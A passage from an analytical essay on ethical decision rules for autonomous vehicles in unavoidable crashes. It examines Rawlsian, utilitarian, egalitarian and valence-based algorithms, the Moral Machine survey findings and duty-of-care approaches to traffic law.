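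Under this rule, the choice could be justified to each person separately, because nobody has to accept more harm than under the most equal action just because others gain. The drawback is that the rule forbids any action that would leave one person even slightly worse off than that, however much the others would gain. Suppose the most equal action gives four people a harm of 5 each, and another gives three of them a harm of 1 and the fourth a harm of 5.1. The second action cuts the total from 20 to 8.1, but the rule forbids it because the fourth person's harm rises by 0.1.

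Another way to protect the worst-off is the maximin principle in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which minimises the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability. A vehicle following that principle alone would choose an action that is certain to hit a pedestrian at 45 km/h over one with a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. De Moura and colleagues avoid this by comparing expected harms.

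### Leben's algorithm and the main objection to it

The philosopher Derek Leben made the best-known Rawlsian proposal in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, finds the lowest probability for each action, and selects the action whose lowest probability is highest.

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. Anyone the car does not endanger has a 99% chance. The algorithm chooses the action whose lowest survival chance is higher, which is 5% for braking against 1% for swerving, so the car brakes and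 hits the four pedestrians.

The main objection is that more people are likely to die. The expected number of deaths is

$$\text{braking: } 4\times0.95+0.01=3.81$$

$$\text{swerving: } 0.99+4\times0.01=1.03$$

The algorithm allows almost three extra expected deaths so that the worst-off person has a 5% chance of survival instead of 1%. It is also very sensitive to small errors in the survival estimates. If the two low figures were swapped, giving the pedestrians 1% and the passenger 5%, the car would swerve. Few vehicles could estimate survival accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

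Philosophical Disquisitions reports two replies from Leben. The first is that every rule has counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently, which is true but would defend any rule equally well. The second is that braking might seem reasonable to people who did not know which of the five they would be.

That reply depends on how such people would treat the odds. With an equal chance of being each person, they would have a 76% chance of dying if the car braked and 21% if it swerved. Self-interested people would surely choose to swerve. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) lists equal probabilities and attitudes to risk among the assumptions that divide Rawls from Harsanyi. Rawls's case for ignoring the odds is more plausible for a whole society, where nobody can calculate them, than for a car that has just estimated everyone's chance of survival. *Against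 Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) also concludes that there is reason to reject Leben's answer.

Leben later gave the number of people harmed a small role in his algorithm. The original version ignored all tied lowest values before comparing the rest. Leben acknowledges in *Ethics for Robots* (2019) that this could rank payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. The revised version, called leximin, removes only one tied value at a time, so it then compares (2, 2) with (1, 2) and selects the first option. If the vehicle must harm either one person or five, and the harm to each would be the same, the original algorithm picks at random and leximin spares the five.

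This does not answer the main objection, because the number of people affects leximin's choice only when the lowest chances of survival are exactly equal, which calculated probabilities rarely are. If the one person would have a 4.9% chance of surviving being hit and each of the five would have a 5% chance, a vehicle following leximin would protect the one.

Philosophical Disquisitions also discusses a perverse incentive. The person most likely to die gets the most protection, so people might have less reason to protect themselves. The blog argues that this worry is overstated, since such crashes are rare and precautions help in all other crashes.

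### Spreading the harm

The egalitarian rule multiplies each person's harm by a measure of how unequal it is, then minimises the sum:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_i \mathrm{var}_i(a)\,h_i(a)$$

De Moura and colleagues do not write out the variance term, but their results match the squared difference between person $i$'s harm and the average for that action. In the example, the average under B is 6.33, so B scores

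$$0.33^2\times6+0.67^2\times7+0.33^2\times6\approx4.4$$

A scores about 270, mostly because the pedestrian's harm is so far above the average.

In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues base this rule on the philosopher John Broome's idea of communal egalitarianism, in which sharing benefits more evenly can make an outcome better overall. The rule addresses the complaint that utilitarianism allows extreme inequality. It also multiplies by the harm itself, so the amount of harm still has some influence.

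That influence disappears when the harms are equal, because every difference from the average is then zero. The action scores zero whether each person's harm is 1 or 20, which is why the rule selects C in the example. Philosophers object that a rule that values equality for its own sake can favour making some people worse off even when nobody gains, which they call the levelling-down objection.

The first step of the contractarian rule has the same flaw, but the second step corrects it because it always allows any action that is better for everyone.

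### What happened in the simulation

De Moura and colleagues tested the rules in the robot simulator Webots, using the scene with two pedestrians and an oncoming car. All three vehicles hit a pedestrian. They chose the same steering command, −40 degrees per second, and differed only in acceleration. The impact speed was 3.1 m/s (11 km/h) for the utilitarian vehicle, which braked, 4.0 m/s (14 km/h) for the contractarian one, which held its speed, and 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) for the egalitarian one, which accelerated.

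Monfort and Mueller's formula, applied to the same car and average pedestrian as before, gives a risk of severe injury of about 4% at the lowest of these speeds and 6% at the highest.

These are the expected harms for the action each vehicle chose and for the runner-up:

| Rule and action | Passengers | Pedestrian 1 | Oncoming car | Pedestrian 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: brake, −40°/s (chosen) | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 | 4.96 |
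| Utilitarian: brake, −20°/s | 3.28 | 0.433 | 6.25 | 0 | 9.96 |
| Contractarian: hold speed, −40°/s (chosen) | 0.383 | 4.38 | 0.730 | 4.00 | 1.83 |
| Contractarian: brake, +40°/s | 3.49 | 0 | 6.76 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian: accelerate, −40°/s (chosen) | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |
| Egalitarian: hold speed, −40°/s | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |

The scores cannot be compared between rules because the utilitarian score is the total harm, the contractarian score is the standard deviation, and the egalitarian score is the weighted sum.

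The contractarian vehicle's choice is easy to check. The average harm is

$$\bar h=\frac{0.383+4.38+0.730+4.00}{4}\approx2.37$$

and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1.99^2+2.01^2+1.64^2+1.63^2}{4}}\approx1.83$$

which matches the published figure. This action, like the egalitarian vehicle's, has a high expected harm for both pedestrians.

The last two rows are a clear case of levelling down. Accelerating is worse for all four road users than holding speed, and raises the total harm from 5.8 to 10.8. It still gets the better egalitarian score, because adding a harm of 4.60 to the second pedestrian brings the average closer to the first pedestrian's harm.

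De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this rule had the worst consequences of the three and suggest replacing the variance. The 2023 chapter keeps the variance but mentions the absolute difference from the average as an alternative. With that measure, holding speed scores 16.1 and accelerating scores 22.2, so the vehicle would not accelerate. But equal harms would still score zero, no matter how large they were.

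### Why the same action has different harms

Braking while steering at −40 degrees per second appears in the results for all three rules, with different harms each time:

| Run | Passengers | Pedestrian 1 | Oncoming car | Pedestrian 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 |
| Contractarian | 3.64 | 0 | 6.94 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 3.77 | 3.34 | 7.20 | 0 |

This is surprising, because de Moura and colleagues say that the vehicle was in the same state each time.

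Projecting harms back from later dilemma states could explain part of the difference, because the rule in use determines what the vehicle would do in those states. The same first action can therefore have different expected harms under different rules.

The utilitarian figures fit this explanation. The harms to the passengers and the oncoming car are exactly a tenth of those in the contractarian run, and in the model this steering command produces the neighbouring result 10% of the time. If that result is a head-on crash, and the intended result leads to a state where the vehicle hits the first pedestrian, the harms would look like those in the first row.

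The contractarian figures are harder to explain. After the same action, that vehicle should have reached the same later state, with the same option of hitting the pedestrian. The contractarian rule favours that option, which has a standard deviation of 1.56 and a largest harm of 3.90, compared with 2.89 and 6.94 for the head-on crash. Hitting the pedestrian spreads harm even more equally than the action the vehicle chose. The runs probably differed in some other way, which the paper does not report.

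The discrepancy undermines the comparison between the rules. Among the listed actions, all three rules choose braking when applied to the utilitarian vehicle's figures and holding speed when applied to the contractarian vehicle's. The difference in the speed at which the vehicles hit the pedestrian (3.1 versus 4.0 m/s) therefore seems to come from the harm estimates, not from a disagreement between those two rules. The rules choose different actions only on the egalitarian vehicle's figures, where the utilitarian and contractarian rules would both hold speed but the egalitarian rule would not. Each published table lists only five or six of the fifteen actions, so the missing ones could change these results.

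### How much the test can tell us

De Moura and colleagues' experiment covers a single scene at low speed, so it cannot test Leben's prediction that a utilitarian vehicle would have fewer collisions overall, while a contractarian one might have fewer fatal collisions. A better test would run each rule through a wide range of scenes and count the injuries. Leben suggests simulating millions of interactions at different speeds and with different numbers of objects.

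The researchers also set the vulnerability constant to 1 for everyone, because the speeds were too low to register on the fatality curves they used. A car occupant and a pedestrian with the same velocity change therefore count as equally harmed, which favours hitting the pedestrian. In a head-on crash, the velocity changes of the two cars add up to the closing speed, which is 10.6 m/s in the contractarian vehicle's figures for braking. Hitting one pedestrian at 4 m/s adds only 4 to the total, even though the pedestrian has no seat belt, airbag or car body for protection.

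One way to correct for this is to divide each harm by the severe-injury threshold that Evans and colleagues use for that kind of road user. With this correction, the contractarian vehicle still holds its speed. The resulting harms have a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the next most equal action.

On the same figures, however, the correction changes which action is best under the utilitarian rule. Holding speed had the lowest total before the correction, but it now totals 1.35, compared with 1.32 for braking and hitting the oncoming car.

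The correction is also mild, because the two thresholds differ by only 12%. If the threshold for car occupants were above about 37 km/h rather than 28, the contractarian vehicle would hit the oncoming car too. The newer injury curves described earlier put that threshold at 55 km/h or more. With a threshold of 70 km/h, the lower end of Lubbe and colleagues' estimate, the standard deviation is 0.14 for the head-on crash and 0.29 for holding speed, and the head-on crash also has lower total harm and a lower largest harm. In this scene, the choice of injury data therefore matters more than the choice between the utilitarian and contractarian rules.

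### Adding a danger threshold

All three rules would allow any action if the resulting amount or distribution of harm were better than under the alternatives. This conflicts with some moral theories. Mbrice and colleagues compare a policy that minimises casualties with a Kantian one, which forbids using people merely as a means, whatever the outcome. De Moura and colleagues also accept that some actions may be unjustifiable even if they minimise harm, and recommend adding rules to exclude them.

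The 2023 chapter by Evans and colleagues adds such limits to the contractarian rule. The revised rule first excludes actions that break traffic law or endanger uninvolved road users. Among the remaining actions, the vehicle chooses the one that minimises the largest expected harm, provided that everyone else's harm stays below a danger threshold, which would correspond to a chosen probability of severe injury. The rule no longer starts from the most equal action, so nobody can veto a large improvement because it slightly increases their own harm.

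In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 7 excludes C because more than one person has a harm of 7.5. The rule then selects B, because its largest harm is lower than A's. A threshold of 5 also excludes B, because the passengers and the other driver each have a harm of 6, so the rule selects A, as the utilitarian rule does. The threshold therefore determines how much harm the vehicle may impose on others to protect the worst-off person.

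Below the threshold, the rule does not limit that exchange. If the pedestrian's harm under B were 8.9, a vehicle with a threshold of 7 would still choose B over A, reducing the pedestrian's harm by 0.1 while raising the harm to the passengers and to the other driver by 5 each. A designer could avoid this by requiring a minimum benefit to the worst-off person, or by giving larger harms extra weight when adding them up.

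Sometimes no action keeps the others below the threshold. This is most likely in fast crashes involving several people, where the choice also matters most. Evans and colleagues then use valence, a weight for each road user's claim to safety, to decide who most needs protection. They give no formula for this step and do not say what the vehicle should do if everyone's valence is equal. The simplest fallback would be to drop the threshold and minimise the largest harm, but the vehicle could then, like Leben's algorithm, endanger many people to help one person slightly.

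## May some people's safety count for more than others'?

The three rules in de Moura and colleagues' simulation give the same weight to equal harms, whoever suffers them. Many people would want exceptions. They might want a vehicle to protect a child before an adult, its own passengers before strangers, or a person on the pavement before someone who ran into the road. Ethical Valence Theory, which the AVEthics group published in 2020, builds such priorities into the vehicle's choice.

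Under the theory, everyone near the vehicle has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severely they would be hurt. Each person also has a valence, a rank or weight that reflects how acceptable society finds it to put their claim first. A moral profile then balances the claims of the vehicle's passengers against those of people outside.

Evans and colleagues illustrate valence with six classes, ranked from highest to lowest: child pedestrians, pedestrians over 65, children in vehicles, vehicle passengers over 65, other adult pedestrians, and other adults in vehicles. A group with more people in the high classes ranks above a group with fewer. A car carrying a child and a 70-year-old therefore outranks one carrying a child and a 40-year-old.

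This hierarchy has odd results. Read literally, it ranks one child on foot above any number of adults, and an elderly passenger protected by a seat belt and a car body above an adult pedestrian. The researchers present it only as one possibility, and the theory would work with a different ranking.

### The two published profiles

Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence unless the vehicle's passengers face a severe risk. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless someone with a higher valence faces a severe risk. A risk is severe if the speed exceeds the thresholds described earlier, such as 7.78 m/s for a frontal car crash and 6.94 m/s for a collision with a pedestrian.

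The published example is the scene described earlier, in which the vehicle can hit an oncoming Citroën, a pedestrian or a wall. The vehicle is a BMW X5 carrying a child and two adults, the Citroën carries a child and an older passenger, and the pedestrian is a child. The pedestrian ranks first, the Citroën's occupants second and the BMW's passengers third. These are the expected harms at two speeds:

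| Speed | Vehicle hits | Passengers | Citroën | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Citroën | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Citroën | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the closing speeds are 23.1 m/s with the Citroën, 14.1 m/s with the pedestrian, a child, and 14.2 m/s with the wall. All three exceed their thresholds. The altruistic vehicle therefore stops protecting the child and hits them to minimise harm to its passengers. The egoistic vehicle would put higher-ranked people at severe risk by hitting either the Citroën or the child, so it hits the wall to minimise harm to those people.

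At 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), the two vehicles swap choices. The closing speeds with the child and the wall fall to 5.63 and 6.07 m/s, below the thresholds. The altruistic vehicle can now spare the child without a severe risk to its passengers, so it hits the wall. The egoistic vehicle hits the child, because that is best for its passengers and the crash no longer counts as severe for the child.

### Why the altruistic vehicle hits the child

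The labels seem to reverse at high speed because each profile gives one group priority and the other a veto against severe risk. The vehicle protects the group with priority in a slow crash, but protects the other group in a fast one, where that group's risk is severe. An altruistic vehicle therefore protects other people only when this poses little risk to its passengers, so the name is misleading for the most dangerous crashes.

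The choice also changes abruptly at 28 km/h. Under the published test, an altruistic vehicle hits the wall if it would reach it at 27 km/h, but hits the child if it would reach the wall at 29 km/h. Between those speeds, the passengers' risk of severe injury in the wall crash rises only from just below 10% to just above it. If the designers used Autoliv's figure of 55 km/h as the threshold, the altruistic vehicle in the 15 m/s example would hit the wall and spare the child.

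These choices depend on the closing-speed mix-up described earlier, although the pseudocode that Evans and colleagues print in the same article tests the passengers' own velocity change. Applying each group's own velocity change gives these results:

| Speed | Profile | Published choice | Choice using own velocity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Altruism | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 15 m/s | Egoism | Wall | Wall |
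| 7.5 m/s | Altruism | Wall | Citroën |
| 7.5 m/s | Egoism | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

At 15 m/s, the altruistic vehicle still hits the child, but for a different reason. The published test counts hitting the child as a severe risk to the passengers because it compares the closing speed with a threshold for pedestrian injuries. But the passengers' velocity barely changes in that crash, so hitting the child is the only action that does not put them at severe risk.

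This result is very sensitive to speed. In the crash with the Citroën, the passengers' velocity changes by about 7.9 m/s, just above the threshold of 7.78 m/s. If the closing speed were 2 km/h lower, the altruistic vehicle would hit the Citroën and spare the pedestrian.

Another flaw in the altruistic profile is that when two actions are equally good for the highest-ranked person, it selects the one that is better for the vehicle's own passengers, even though the Citroën's occupants outrank them. This is why the vehicle hits the Citroën at 7.5 m/s. If the second-ranked group's safety came before the passengers' in the tie-break, the vehicle would hit the wall instead.

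### Weights instead of ranks

In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues also treat valence as a number that multiplies each person's harm. The utilitarian rule then becomes

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_i w_i\,h_i(a)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight for road user $i$. If every weight is 1, the totals at 15 m/s are 23.7 for the Citroën, 16.7 for the pedestrian and 14.2 for the wall. At 7.5 m/s they are 14.4, 6.7 and 5.4. The vehicle hits the wall at both speeds, and a higher weight for the child only strengthens that choice. A weighted sum can also change its choice as speed rises, but only where the two options are about equally bad.

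The researchers suggest setting the weights by deciding what the vehicle should do in each of a set of standard dilemmas, then searching for weights that produce those decisions. This makes the vehicle's choices consistent, but somebody still has to decide what it should do in each standard dilemma.

In ordinary driving, the weights multiply the proximity penalty. With a weight of 1.5, an 80-point penalty for being near a pedestrian becomes 120 points, which favors keeping a greater distance.

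Azim Shariff, a psychologist who has studied public opinion on these choices, told Inside Science that a car's exact position on the road seldom seems to pose an ethical dilemma. But over millions or billions of such situations, either more cyclists or more passengers will die, which he and his colleagues call the "statistical trolley problem". If dilemmas are rare, valences may affect more people by changing how much room a vehicle leaves them than by changing which crash it chooses.

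### Which differences may count?

The strongest reason to give some people's safety extra weight is that they are physically vulnerable, as pedestrians are without a car body or airbag. But a person's claim to safety already depends on how badly they would be hurt, so the extra weight counts their vulnerability twice. This may be a useful correction when the harm estimate is as crude as velocity change, but it would be unnecessary with a good injury model.

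A full account of vulnerability would also include personal features. In US fatality data that Goodall cites on pairs of drivers who crash into each other, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A vehicle that used these figures to minimise deaths would tend to hit young, sober men. Goodall expects that many people would be disturbed if cars used facial recognition to estimate such features.

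Goodall's best-known example is a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the vehicle minimises harm, it hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Goodall argues that many would consider this unfair, because it targets people who paid for safety rather than those who did not. Minimising harm would also direct the vehicle towards cars with better safety ratings.

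Evans and colleagues add that sparing the rider without a helmet would discourage helmet use and so make the roads more dangerous. The opposite rule, hitting the rider without a helmet, would look like a punishment for breaking the law. They suggest it might be wise to leave helmets out of the valence criteria. Readers who answered dilemmas of this kind in Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) preferred random chance to an informed decision.

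The incentive argument is probably weak in practice, because a helmet helps in every crash, while a vehicle would very rarely have to choose between two riders. The fairness argument is a better reason for ignoring the helmet, because it does not depend on how often the choice arises.

Partiality towards passengers is harder to assess. Evans and colleagues argue that passengers may reasonably see the vehicle as acting on their behalf and expect some loyalty from it, especially when they could be killed. If vehicles ignored this, people might refuse to use them, and society would lose the safety benefits. But passengers chose to travel by car and gain from the trip, while a pedestrian exposed to the car gains nothing. The car also physically protects its passengers. These points make it hard to justify severely injuring a pedestrian to save a passenger from a mild injury, though they do not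 rule out all partiality.

One argument for protecting children first is that a child has more life to lose. An elderly person can reply that the right to safety does not shrink with age, and Germany's ethics commission rejected any distinction based on age or other personal features. Evans and colleagues warn against confusing age's effect on how badly a crash would hurt someone, which is a medical fact, with its effect on how much a society values that person's survival, which varies between cultures. A designer could include age when estimating injuries but refuse to value people's survival differently because of it.

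It also seems fair for the person who caused the danger to bear more of the risk. However, a vehicle's sensors can detect that someone has entered its path, but not why. The man in Dallas was in front of a Waymo because another car had thrown him there, and a child may not understand the danger. Even an adult who carelessly crosses in the wrong place does not deserve a severe injury. A rule against endangering uninvolved road users is easier to defend because it can be applied without judging anyone's guilt.

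### What the Moral Machine found

The largest survey on these questions is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pairs of outcomes for a car that could not avoid killing someone, and clicked the one they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

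For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other. People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The difference for age was 0.49, which means people spared the young about three times in four when choosing between young and old. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

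The answers depended more on country than on personal characteristics. None of six such characteristics, including age and income, had a sizeable effect on any preference among the 492,921 people who reported them. The 130 countries with enough data fell into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. People in more economically unequal countries favoured characters of high social status more strongly.

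Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected, so it may not represent any country's population. Respondents also knew exactly who would die and how old those people were, information that no real vehicle could have.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine made people choose whom to kill, so nobody could answer that the car should ignore age or sex. They put simplified questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those given the extra option chose equal treatment.

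Because "treat equally" is an attractive phrase, a second study of 843 Americans instead described the option as deciding who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. In a third study of 993 people, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of victims, to one that also considered personal features.

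In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new wording had cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common setting was equality for sex, fitness and social status, but most settings for age still favoured the young.

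With both methods, then, people didn't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status, but the results for age differed. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Both methods could have influenced the answers. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier forced choices, and "treat equally" is an appealing option that leaves open whom the car should hit. The evidence does not settle whether the public wants vehicles to put children first.

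### Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online studies run through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants approved of vehicles that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in ones that protect passengers. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) notes that participants also opposed laws requiring such sacrifice and would be less willing to buy an autonomous car under them.

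This is a social dilemma because each buyer gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all buyers make it. Suppose a protective setting lowers its owner's risk by 1 unit and raises the risk to pedestrians by 3 units in total. Each owner does better with the setting, whatever others choose. But if everyone uses it and also walks, each person's risk falls by 1 unit as a passenger and rises by 3 as a pedestrian.

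How researchers ask the question may exaggerate the conflict. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper on perspective-taking, Martin and colleagues argue that a fair test of utilitarian preferences gives people an equal chance of being the passenger or the pedestrian. Someone who imagines being only the passenger mostly reports self-interest.

People also seem more generous when they face a risk instead of certain death. Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample in Germany how autonomous vehicles should manoeuvre, and participants were willing to take on some risk to benefit other road users. This suggests the conflict may be milder in ordinary driving, where a vehicle distributes small risks.

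The crash rule people say they prefer is also weak evidence of what they will buy, because buyers compare many features at once. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) uses a more realistic experiment, in which 1,032 Koreans weighed a vehicle's ethical logic against accident liability and safety performance.

### What public preferences can justify

The Moral Machine began as a description of what people prefer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the later use of its data to judge whether an algorithm acts morally. The fact that most people would spare the young does not show that a vehicle ought to. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the same objection to any method that combines individual preferences, because those preferences may express prejudice instead of a view about justice.

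Bigman and Gray point out that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white victims, the combined answers might have shown a racial bias. Nobody would conclude that cars should act on that bias.

Combining preferences causes a further problem even when nobody is prejudiced. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a proposal to turn Moral Machine answers into a rule for vehicles. The software estimates the weight each participant gives to features such as age, combines these weights, uses the result to score each option, and picks the option with the highest score. If 60% of people give a weight of +1 to sparing the younger person and 40% give −1, the average is +0.2. The vehicle therefore spares the younger person every time, and the minority's views never affect the outcome.

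Being outvoted harms a minority more if it is also the group at risk. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that following the majority's intuitions could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

Surveys are still useful for predicting how people will react. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time an autonomous vehicle sacrifices children, and a government that chooses to ignore age should be ready to explain why. Preferences can also reasonably decide between two morally acceptable rules, though they cannot make an unfair rule fair. For example, they could settle whether passengers should accept a 5% or a 10% risk of severe injury to spare someone else.

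Evans and colleagues seem to have moved towards this view. Their 2020 article lists height, age and gender among the features a valence could reflect, and bases its example hierarchy partly on the Moral Machine. The 2023 chapter still mentions age and gender, but says that a valence must not measure someone's popularity and should include factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability. Designers would then need an argument for each factor as well as a survey.

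### Who should set the profile?

One option is to let the owner or passenger decide. In 2017, the lawyers Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that passengers could turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The philosopher Jason Millar supports user choice with the example of a car approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the car's path. *What should AI see?* summarises his view that engineers and manufacturers should not make this decision, because it should reflect the individuality of the people involved.

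This argument works best when the passenger risks only their own life, as when they choose to sacrifice themselves by hitting the wall. Setting the knob to egoistic imposes a risk on pedestrians who had no say. Given what Bonnefon and colleagues found, many owners would probably choose that setting, which would lead to the social dilemma. A regulator could let owners adjust the setting only towards protecting others, but an owner who did so would also be choosing for any children in the car.

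Owners would also need to understand what they were choosing. Someone who selected risk-averse altruism to protect child pedestrians would not expect it to make the car hit the child at 54 km/h, as it does in the published example. A setting expressed as the largest risk passengers would accept would be less misleading than a moral label.

Manufacturers have the technical knowledge, but they also have a commercial reason to favour their customers. Goodall asks who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the risk of the buyer's own family. He wants developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists to agree on open standards to limit excessive self-protection.

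Shaw and Schneble, in *Advance Car-Crash Planning*, propose that humans and cars make crash decisions jointly, partly because people alone cannot process the situation fast enough. Advance planning would give people time to reflect, but they would still have to agree on whose instructions count when the passenger and the pedestrian want different things.

That is the strongest argument for public rules, since only a public body can represent both. Public rules could also prevent the social dilemma, because no owner could gain by choosing a car that favored its passengers more. The main risk is that people would keep driving themselves rather than buy cars that follow the rules. If automated vehicles are much safer than human drivers, a strict rule about rare dilemmas could then cause more deaths than it prevented.

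Public rules also apply only within a country's borders. Spain is in the Moral Machine's Western cluster and France is in its Southern one, so if governments followed those surveys, a car driving from Spain into France would have to change how much priority it gave to young people. A rule that ignored personal features would avoid this problem and would not require the car to estimate anyone's age.

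## What do traffic law and official rules require?

A public rule can remove some of the vehicle's options before the software compares any harms, without ranking people. The revised contractarian rule in the 2023 chapter by Evans and colleagues excludes actions that break traffic law or endanger uninvolved road users. They suggest banning the vehicle from the pavement in every situation to protect the people on it.

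One argument for following traffic law in a dilemma is that it already settles conflicting claims in ordinary driving. If a vehicle stopped following the law in a dilemma, whoever fared worse could fairly ask why, perhaps in court. Uninvolved people may not know about the danger, and they may not have chosen to take part in what caused it.

These limits alone can decide the outcome. In the scene with the Citroën, the pedestrian and the wall, swerving either way breaks traffic law, so the only action left is to go straight and hit the pedestrian. Under the utilitarian rule, the car would hit the wall instead.

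### Crossing a solid line to save someone

The 2020 article by Evans and colleagues instead puts avoiding harm before obeying traffic law.

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. With the delay and braking used earlier, the car hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 35% risk of severe injury at that speed. If the car swerves instead, it can move about 3.4 metres sideways before reaching the pedestrian. That is enough to miss them, but the car would have to cross a solid line into the opposite lane, which is empty.

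Under the 2020 rule, the car crosses the line. It also crosses with the 2023 rule in place. That rule seems to forbid crossing, but it applies only once every available action leads to a collision. Here one action does not, so the normal driving policy stays in control.

The two versions differ if a rubbish bin has blown into the other lane. Every action then ends in a collision, which makes this a dilemma situation. Under the 2020 version, the car compares the harms and hits the bin. Under the 2023 version, the car must obey traffic law, so it stays behind the line and hits the pedestrian. It would be strange to let a car break the law to avoid a pedestrian when the other lane is clear, but not when doing so would dent its bumper.

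The 2020 rule is therefore better, at least when the offence endangers nobody. The fairness argument is persuasive when a car breaks the law in a way that harms or endangers someone else, but nobody has grounds to complain when a car crosses an empty lane. In a report published by the European Commission (2020), an expert group also recommended considering when automated vehicles may depart from traffic rules.

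The pavement ban is easier to defend than the rule about solid lines, because people may be standing in doorways or behind parked vans where the car's sensors cannot detect them. But it has the same flaw when the sensors can confirm that the pavement is empty.

### Gerdes's duty-of-care view

Ford has a policy of always following the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes recalls that he and colleagues at Ford began their work on the problem by asking whether this policy applies to automated driving, and when a vehicle may ethically break traffic law.

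*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the duty of care that road users owe each other under US law. Drivers must act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their vehicles. The paper ranks an autonomous vehicle's obligations, putting its duty of care to everyone first, avoiding harm second and following the traffic code third. Under these principles, the vehicle may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

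When the vehicle predicts a collision, its planner looks for a path in this order:

1. A path that avoids the collision, keeps a proper distance from everyone and obeys traffic law.
2. A path that avoids the collision and obeys traffic law, but passes too close to whoever is already in the way.
3. A path that avoids the collision by breaking traffic law, as long as it brings nobody else too close and ends with the vehicle driving legally again or in a safe state.
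4. If there is no such path, the hardest braking and steering that will soften the collision without endangering anyone else.

D'Amato and colleagues apply this to a pedestrian who steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The vehicle crosses the line if the opposite lane is empty. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane without calculating which crash would cause less harm, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian.

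The reasoning is that the pedestrian and the vehicle are already in conflict, whereas the people in the oncoming car are not. Swerving would use those people to solve someone else's problem. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded that it is wrong to violate one person's rights to get a better overall result. They accept that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but expect people to trust vehicles that respect everyone's rights and do not calculate what each person is worth.

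The approach also needs much less information than a comparison of harms, because the vehicle does not have to estimate injuries, ages or the weight of the oncoming car. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes goes further and proposes the duty of care as the main safety goal for the whole design.

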